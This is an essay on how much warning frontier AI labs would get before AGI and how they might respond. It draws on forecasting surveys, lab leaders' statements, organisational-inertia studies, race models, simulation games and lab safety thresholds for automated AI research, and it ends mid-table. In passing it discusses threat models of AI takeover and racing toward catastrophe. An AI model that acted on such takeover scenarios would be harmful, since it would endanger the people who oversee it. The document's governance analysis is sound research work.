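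LEAP's panellists have gradually raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040. Over the nine months from mid-2025, the experts' average rating on a ten-point scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The AI Impacts surveys cover a longer period and a much larger group. In them, published AI researchers estimate the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of all four rounds: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT showed people outside the labs what the labs already knew how to build.

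In eight years, the researchers' estimate of the time remaining fell from 45 years to 18, or by about 3.4 years for every year that passed. If it kept falling at that rate until machines could do everything, the survey would show three years remaining when only about eleven months were left. The trend may not continue, but a lab that waited for the survey's estimate to reach three years would be relying on the trend to stop.

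Anyone relying on the survey would also have to wait for its results, since the researchers collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. They invited authors from six leading academic venues, and 10% replied. The researchers think the sample probably underrepresents people at frontier labs, which publish less in those venues than they used to.

AI researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In a smaller poll in October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

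### AI 2027 and the forecasters who changed their minds twice

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake, at least at first. In this detailed scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and improves itself far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that forecast as remarkably accurate but lists three errors. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

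The title *AI 2027* was already slightly misleading when it was published. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had moved to 2028 while he was writing.

Early in 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had already rebuilt the model behind their forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, gives their new dates as the early 2030s for AI that codes by itself and 2034 for superintelligence.

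In December 2025 the forecasters pushed their dates back, largely because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it had fully automated coding. But that speedup was apparently beginning at Anthropic around then. When METR investigated the company the following autumn, it dated the acceleration from October 2025 and attributed most of it to the use of AI.

They reversed themselves in November 2026, after METR published. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites their latest update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In under a year, some of the most careful forecasters in the field had moved their predicted date three to five years later and then returned to roughly where they began. If a lab had based its plans on their forecasts, the revisions could have been larger than the three years' warning it hoped for.

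Others changed their minds at the same time. Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, now predicted very rapid progress very soon, said an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks many of these people were late to update. He suggests METR's findings should have been expected, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. He thinks there is somewhat less than a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027.

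If he is right that the evidence was already public, the delay of several months happened because people didn't believe the labs until someone independent had checked their claims. That caution is sensible towards companies with something to sell.

### What lab leaders said, and to whom

In August 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He did not say that AGI would arrive by 2026, though people often quote him as forecasting that. His prediction about conversation has held up well, although he set no test for it. Whether it also succeeds as a forecast of AGI depends on whose definition one uses.

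His forecast of March 2025 was more precise. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The six months ended in September 2025. In May 2026, by Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged. So the 90% forecast was at least eight months late inside the company best placed to fulfil it, and later still elsewhere. He was right about the direction but too confident about the date, much like *AI 2027*.

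Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Nobody can check that claim until people agree that OpenAI has built AGI. In the same post he said that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce, a prediction hedged enough to be hard to refute. Companies did start using coding agents that year, but in METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

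OpenAI's most precisely dated claims are its goals. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to HotNews.ro, he warned that OpenAI might completely fail to reach the second goal. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first, although its agents still often needed human help on longer tasks.

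OpenAI's eleven-month forecast was successful, with the large qualification that OpenAI set the target, defined it and measured the result. A company can also work towards its own goals, so meeting one is partly evidence of effort as well as foresight. The 2028 goal will be a harder test, because an automated researcher is supposed to choose its own questions. If OpenAI reaches it on time, the public will have had 29 months' notice, seven months short of three years.

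None of this settles what lab leaders believe in private. Forecasting that AGI is near helps labs sell shares, and they have made such forecasts to investors. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic, in a pitch for funding, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic may have believed this, but it would have had reason to say it either way.

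Statements that go against the speaker's interest are better evidence. Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 *Bloomberg* article reports that Altman told his staff he was open to slowing the company down. A chief executive gains little with investors by saying that. People interviewed anonymously also have less reason to exaggerate, since nobody can use an unnamed scientist's opinion to raise money.

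### Researchers speaking anonymously

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left them, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. They had invited 182 people, many found through papers on self-improving AI, related workshops and personal contacts, so the group had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers.

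Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvements, whereas academics more often thought it would take new ideas. Everyone from a frontier lab said that colleagues discussed these scenarios regularly, and some said that their leaders encouraged these discussions. An academic said that people who raise the subject at a university risk looking like crackpots. In terms of the four kinds of noticing, many of the labs' staff had noticed by the summer of 2025 and some leaders were at least talking about it, but this doesn't show whether anyone had changed a budget because of it.

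Each side had an explanation for the other's view. A former lab researcher said that people inside had watched one argument after another against rapid progress turn out to be false. A professor said that academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge. Sceptics pointed out that labs have reason to overpromise because they depend on investors. Several lab researchers acknowledged that firm believers are more likely to join a lab. If so, a lab could be full of people who expect AGI soon whether or not it is coming, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

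Field and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds. Eight named coding ability, and several of them cited METR's time horizon. One lab scientist was already planning on a four-month doubling time and suggested watching for a horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. "If that's true, then you can put it on a calendar," the scientist said. At that rate, five doublings would take until the spring of 2027. But METR credited Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, and at the same doubling time the horizon would reach 40 hours in about August. METR's tests could no longer measure horizons that long, so the milestone may have passed that summer without anyone being able to confirm it.

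Other milestones have proved just as ambiguous. A nonprofit researcher wanted to see AI make AI researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff have since put their own gain at about twelve times, while METR estimated that the company overall was progressing only twice as fast. The same researcher thought a model that could train another mid-sized model entirely by itself would be convincing, even if it succeeded only occasionally. A doctoral student wanted AI to invent a new method for the later stages of training and show that it worked on a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). An industry researcher would watch for AI that can judge the quality of research ideas in a field it wasn't trained on.

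That last suggestion relates to a distinction 15 participants drew between having research ideas and carrying them out. Most expected having ideas to be harder for AI, though two thought producing ideas was easy and picking the good ones was hard. OpenAI's reports from a year later fit this well. Its agents were carrying out far more of the work, but its researchers still complained about the agents' taste.

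Of the twenty participants who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that could substantially speed up AI research, ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary by company. (The figure in the paper's abstract is 17 of 25, apparently for the looser claim that labs and governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.) The most common reason given for secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants also mentioned computing power, because chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. But a startup founder thought people overestimate the chances of secrecy, since labs have to raise perhaps $20 billion a year and show investors growing revenue.

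Both sides can claim some support from events in 2026. OpenAI released its Astra models widely, but only after using them internally, and Anthropic spent months working with a finished model it had not released. The forecasting researcher in the study had named heavy internal-only use of very advanced systems as a sign that progress was about to accelerate, but outsiders will usually learn about such use late.

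### The evidence people say they would need

In a small study from the same summer, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, how much particular evidence would change their forecasts. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that "effective compute" would grow at least as much in a two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

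The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%. They would have learned little from better results on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027.

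So it would take evidence of very advanced AI to make the two groups agree. On the illustrative scale where AGI corresponds to tasks of one working year, a system that can do a month's work is about 3.6 doublings short of AGI. Closing that gap would take 14 months if task length doubles every four months, and 25 months if it doubles every seven. A lab with both kinds of people on its board would probably get less than three years' notice if it waited for them to agree.

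Even if the superforecasters and experts had agreed about the pace, they would still have disagreed about its consequences. The superforecasters' median chance for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, was below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. The gap did not close when they assumed a threefold acceleration. There were 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians matter less than the size of the gap.

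The acceleration question is still open, but a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the end of 2026, so progress in 2027 and 2028 will largely decide it. METR estimated a doubling of the pace for Anthropic, with a plausible range up to three times, though it used a different measure and covered only one company.

### A forecast of alarm

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a post from late 2024, predicted that employees at the leading AI companies would see AGI coming. It expected AGI, meaning AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, by the end of 2027. It predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would competently do coding tasks lasting several days. Employees at the leading companies would be "thoroughly freaked out" and would expect, within two years, AI that beats people at 95% of virtual jobs. The US government would then lock down the companies.

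The prediction about agents was roughly half right. METR found in May 2026 that agents could complete software projects lasting days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but in the autumn OpenAI's agents still finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. The lockdown had not happened by November.

In September 2026, according to Insider.gr, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. In response, the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams said publicly that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next decade. Employees had already written a letter in July. But people who resign or speak out are not a random sample of a lab's staff, and fearing extinction within ten years is different from expecting AGI within two. No published survey shows how many employees hold the belief that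 the post described.

In February 2026 the post's author moved the median date for AGI to the end of 2029, because the predictions for 2025 had been slightly too bullish and progress on benchmarks had sped up AI research less than expected. The public alarm of September 2026 came 15 months before AGI if the original date is right, or 39 months before, slightly more than three years, if the revised date is right.

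## Why organisations respond late or fast: firms, race models and simulation games

A lab with frightened employees won't change its strategy unless the people who control its staff and money decide to. Companies have often responded late despite plenty of warning, and researchers have spent half a century studying why. They mostly studied older industries, so their findings need some adapting before they apply to AI.

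### Firms that had warning

The 1973 oil embargo caught many big companies off guard. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of them had modern forecasting and planning systems, whereas people had blamed earlier business surprises on a lack of modern forecasting. He thought such systems needed more precise information than anyone has early on.

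Ansoff called early, vague information "weak signals" and described five levels of knowledge. At the first, managers only sense a threat or an opportunity. At the second they know its source, and at the third they know roughly how large its effects will be and when they will come. At the fourth they know how they could respond, and at the fifth they can predict the outcome. A company can draw up a detailed plan only near the top of this scale, when it may have too little time left to carry it out. Ansoff therefore proposed responding in stages. A firm that only senses a threat can watch it more closely. Once it knows the source, it can become more flexible, for instance by avoiding long contracts, and leave direct action until the threat is clear.

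On this scale the labs are probably between the second and third levels. They know where AGI is likely to come from, but not when. By Ansoff's reasoning, that is already enough to justify taking some steps to become more flexible.

Most firms don't manage even the early stages. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones write in *Building Hyper-Awareness* (2023) that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss them as anomalies, mainly because they are bad at amplifying them. How weak a signal looks also depends on who sees it. A four-hour time horizon might alarm a researcher who has followed METR's chart for years and mean nothing to a finance director. Even when someone understands the signal, the firm may not act on it. Ansoff added in a later book, *Implanting Strategic Management* (1984), that powerful managers can block information that threatens their position.

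Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a different explanation in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to do things the same way each time, which makes it hard to change. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with age and size, and to be strongest in a few core features, including an organisation's stated goals and marketing strategy. They also defined inertia relative to how fast an organisation's surroundings change. A company that needs two years to reorganise is flexible in a market that changes every ten years but rigid in one that changes every six months.

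Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of how newspapers responded to digital publishing, helps explain how a company can react strongly and still change very little. Gilbert distinguished failing to invest in something new from failing to change how the company works. When newspaper managers saw the internet as a serious threat, they invested in it. But they also centralised decisions, experimented less and relied more on what they already had, so they tended to reproduce the printed newspaper online. Fear of a rival could similarly lead a lab's leaders to approve a much larger safety budget without changing how they decide on a launch.

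Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how capable engineers can get used to a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had first found damage to a seal after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but they analysed what they had found, concluded there was a margin of safety, and accepted the damage. Later flights came back with more, and each safe return seemed to confirm that it was tolerable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules rather than broken them to keep to a schedule. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They could not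 prove the danger from their data, and their managers overruled them.

The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. A lab that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe has similarly limited evidence, and that evidence comes from models less capable than each new one it releases.

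A lab can't use these studies to estimate how many months it will lose by responding late. Kaplan and Henderson, who study how firms handle technological change, complain that the field has many plausible but often conflicting explanations and no comprehensive theory. The explanations they list include fear of competing with one's own products, the influence of current customers, rigid routines and the way senior managers think. They add that a company learns what to reward at the same time as it learns what to do. A lab that has always promoted people for shipping models may therefore not know how to recognise good work by people who decide when to hold a model back.

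### Microsoft and the internet

Large companies sometimes change direction quickly, and Microsoft's move to the internet is a well-documented case. On 25 January 1994 a young employee, J Allard, wrote a memo urging the company to build internet support into Windows. Bill Gates, the chief executive, held a retreat about the internet that April, but the company's main online project remained MSN, a closed service for paying subscribers. Netscape released its web browser in December 1994 and quickly dominated the market. On 26 May 1995 Gates sent his executives a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave", in which he gave the internet "the highest level of importance".

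Microsoft presented its new strategy publicly on 7 December 1995 and created an internet division in February 1996. *Inside Microsoft*, a *Business Week* cover story from that July, reported that the division had 2,500 staff.

If Allard's memo was the first signal, Microsoft's recognition delay was 16 months. Its response time was about six months if measured to the announcement, or nearly nine if measured to the creation of the new division. Recognition therefore took about twice as long as response, even though the evidence was public and an employee had written it down for his bosses.

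Microsoft responded quickly because Gates had the authority to order it, the company had plenty of cash, and its engineers could move to similar work on a different product. Gates also didn't ask anyone to give up growth. Microsoft kept Windows at the centre of its business and built the browser into it, which became the main subject of the government's 1998 antitrust case. The response was close to Gilbert's pattern, in which a company moves resources quickly but keeps its old way of doing business.

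### How a lab differs

Newspapers lost advertising to a technology that other people had built. A frontier lab is trying to build AGI itself, so it has much less reason to fear that AGI will ruin its business. OpenAI and Anthropic are also young, having started in 2015 and 2021, and some of their founders still run them. Google DeepMind, however, belongs to a much older and larger company. In these respects a lab is more like Microsoft in 1995 than like a newspaper, and its leaders could probably redirect it within months.

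But that applies mainly to speeding up. Buying more chips or moving researchers onto a promising method doesn't change a lab's goals or how it makes money. Slowing down would change both, and Hannan and Freeman expected those features to be the hardest to change. So a lab might take six months to respond to evidence by speeding up, but two years to respond to the same evidence by slowing down.

The labs' resemblance to NASA is more worrying. Both launch repeatedly, under pressure, with a hazard that nobody can measure exactly. NASA had two advantages over the labs. It recovered the boosters after each flight and could inspect the seals, and it had no competitor who would carry on when it stopped. It kept the shuttles on the ground for 32 months after the accident. A lab considering even a short pause has to think about its rivals.

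### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical treatment of that problem is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is

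c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one.

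Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the other teams' choices (a Nash equilibrium). Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes its AI more dangerous if the team wins. The team stops cutting where the two effects balance.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. Team A's capability is 1.5 and team B's is 1.2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, so A wins and there is no risk.

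If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, by 0.75 to 0.6, but with a 25% chance of disaster.

If A and B each know both capabilities, A has to worry that B will win by cutting safety further. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 1.0, and B can win by dropping its own safety to 0.19, for a score of 1.01. B's AI would then probably cause a disaster, but B prefers a 19% chance of success to letting A win, which it values at zero. A can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3. That raises A's score to 1.2, which B can match only by taking no precautions. A wins again, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

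The two teams are the same in all three cases, and the better one always wins. The results are less extreme when averaged over all possible capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster in several versions of the race, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
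| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when nobody knows anything. In the fourth row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters less, sharing all information is safer than keeping it private, because a weak team that can't see its rivals takes large risks and may win. Adding three teams to the first race raises the danger most when nobody knows anything, from 0% to 60%.

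In the model, a disaster can become more likely when labs know more about their own position or one another's, which is a problem for anyone who wants labs to forecast AGI better. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to the no-information case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In 2026, labs know much more about their own position from internal measurements. They would also know more about one another's positions if companies published their best internal scores every three months, as Cotra proposes.

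The result depends on strong assumptions, though. Teams choose once, can't make agreements, and win everything or nothing. Only the teams get information, so no regulator or customer can use it to demand more safety, whereas the main audience for Cotra's scores is outsiders.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead describes a race where safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, but only the developer who ignores safety bears the risk. In that race, individual and collective interests conflict only for some combinations of risk and timing. A leak of customers' data by a lab's model is closer to this case, while a lab losing control of an AGI is closer to the one that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

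The risk of a shared catastrophe can also do little to deter firms from racing. Economists usually expect firms to delay an irreversible investment when a mistake would be very costly, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who race however large the catastrophe is. For example, if a lab is certain that its rival will launch an equally dangerous system next month, waiting won't protect it, and it will also lose the prize. A catastrophe ten times worse would give it no more reason to wait.

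The case for racing is weakest where it assumes certainty about the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and people may overestimate the benefits of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

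### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reply that developers aren't necessarily in that kind of race. They name five conditions that make a developer more likely to cooperate on safety. The developer trusts the others to cooperate (high trust), and everyone gains a lot if all of them cooperate (shared upside). It loses little by being careful when a rival isn't (low exposure), and gains little by being careless when a rival is careful (low advantage). Everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful (shared downside).

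One inequality can hold all five. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful pays if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where *a* is the value of both being careful, *b* of being careful alone, *c* of being careless alone, and *d* of both being careless. In an invented case, let *a* be 10, *b* 0, *c* 9 and *d* 3. A lab should then be careful only if it is at least 75% sure of its rival. If a careful lab loses less when its rival cheats, so that *b* rises to 2, it needs to be only 50% sure. A customer who promises not to switch suppliers during a safety delay would have that effect.

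Askell and her co-authors therefore want to change the conditions. They suggest correcting mistaken beliefs, such as that developers can safely ignore risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. They also want developers to think about absolute gains, whereas the race model's enmity term concerns only relative gains.

They see shared knowledge as a way to build trust. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises largely because the two papers are about different kinds of information. In the race model, a team learns how capable its rival is and can work out how careful it can be and still win. Cooperation depends on learning whether the rival is keeping to the agreement. A lab could in principle let inspectors confirm its precautions without revealing how capable its next AI model is, though this is hard when the precautions depend on the model's abilities.

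### Forty-three games

Neither model includes people, but several hundred have played *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Most games had eight to twelve players, though five held at conferences had between 20 and 60. The players form four teams, which represent the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity, and it can keep either choice secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. When a team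 deploys it, a dice roll decides whether it is safe, and the odds are better if the team has done the safety research.

In the simulation games, companies nearly always ended up racing when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important, but often neglected it themselves until the last moment. Governments mostly reacted to the problems of the previous generation of AI. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually cheated. More than one team often reached the final technology on the same turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it.

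No team delayed deploying the final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many of the players already knew and cared about AI risk. In some games, players did pause development before anyone had the final system, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this often led to better outcomes. If real executives behave similarly, a lab that recognises AGI only when it is nearly finished will probably be too late to hold back.

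These games are limited evidence. The facilitators designed the game, decided the results of many moves and wrote the paper, partly from memory because they had documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the racing itself isn't much of a finding. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and only four of the games were for AI companies.

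The game setting also discourages waiting. A player who deploys on the last turn might win, and is in no personal danger whatever the outcome. The game ends before customers or a court could punish a reckless company. Real labs held back some of their work in 2026, so the games may understate how much restraint labs would show, at least for systems short of AGI.

The technology in the game is more reassuring evidence of the designers' judgement. In 2019 they made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would conclude it might outpace their own expectations. By 2024 they thought the exaggerated pace had proved surprisingly accurate.

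### What pulls on the labs now

Spending commitments for computing are the strongest evidence that labs can act on AGI years in advance. In November 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years and expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that revenue. A company is unlikely to commit that much without a strong belief about where AI is going.

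The same contracts make it harder to slow down. Ansoff advised firms facing an unclear threat to keep their options open, but a lab that has promised to pay for data centres until the 2030s has limited its options. It must keep paying even if it delays a model. It can use idle chips for safety research or to serve customers with older models, and it may be able to renegotiate, but its growth plans probably depend on selling better models.

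Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 adds investors who can sell whenever growth disappoints, and a share price that staff can check daily. The listing may also give the public better information, because a listed company has to tell investors about material risks and they can sue if it misleads them. Executives therefore have a reason to avoid exaggerating progress or hiding danger. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh profit against a stated public purpose. This gives them some legal cover for an expensive pause, though it won't protect the share price.

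American officials have refused to slow AI down for fear of China. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the inequality above, he gave *p* a low value and *b* a very bad one. A lab that wants to slow down therefore can't count on the US government to restrain its rivals. Labs that don't want to slow down can also use China as a respectable excuse.

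Staff can push in the opposite direction, since a lab can replace its chips more easily than its best researchers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he was back within five days. But they used their power to restore the company's direction along with him. Employees who own shares also lose money if their company falls behind. The letter and resignation of 2026 show that some employees want more caution, but not that most would quit over it.

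Liability can also work quickly once somebody has suffered harm. On 26 August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it was already working on parental controls, and it introduced them on 29 September, less than five weeks after the suit. A lawsuit makes the risk personal for the developer, as in *To regulate or not*. Liability is much less useful against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and the victims may not survive to sue.

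Reputation may be the most promising of these pressures, because one company's accident can hurt the whole industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, since another accident anywhere could have closed them all. Nine months is fast for an entire industry, but the utilities acted only after an accident. Most of them were also regional monopolies, which could show their faults to the others without risking the loss of customers, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to the same customers.

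## What labs have promised to do when signals appear

The nuclear utilities agreed to inspect one another only after an accident. Frontier labs have tried to do better by writing down in advance what they will do when certain signs appear. How much these promises help depends on what triggers them and how early, who decides, what the lab must then do, and how easily the lab can change them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

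The oldest and most drastic promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

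This trigger is a forecast, so it could go off before anyone has measured a dangerous capability. If the forecast is good, it gives about two years' warning, not three. The trigger would also cause many false alarms, because even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts the odds slightly above even, the rival will miss the two-year date almost half the time.

The Charter doesn't name anyone to estimate those odds or judge whether a rival is safety-conscious. The clause also covers only a rival that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so OpenAI never has to use it while it believes it is leading. OpenAI appears never to have invoked it. Jack Clark's estimate of at least 60% for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 is fairly close to the trigger, and he works for a rival that presents itself as safety-minded. But his estimate was for the whole industry, including OpenAI.

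The clause was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, though its standing is unclear. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) reports that Sam Altman published five new principles in April that omit the clause and mention AGI twice, versus twelve times in the Charter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's change of corporate structure, lists the commitment as surviving that change along with the rest of the Charter.

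### Thresholds for automated research

The labs' safety frameworks rely mostly on measurements rather than forecasts. The three best-known labs all have thresholds for AI that does AI research, but set them at different levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progresses at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it saw over an extended period before AI contributed much. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly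 be a substantial cause of the acceleration, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. In March 2025 it had two thresholds, the lower of which was AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic concedes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

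The July version also narrowed the definition. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, so it no longer considers the threshold crossed when AI tools only keep research from slowing down, even if they are making a large difference. That aim is reasonable, but the change came just a week before 15 July, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold as of that date. METR's central estimate of the acceleration is 1.9 times, just short of double, with wide uncertainty on either side.

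Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. In the November poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to such an engineer, which suggests the model was at or near "High". The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

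The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two thresholds. A model reaches the first when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

| Lab | AI speeds up research | AI takes over research | What must follow |
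|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at double the old pace | Could replace all its researchers | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; a delay only under conditions about rivals |
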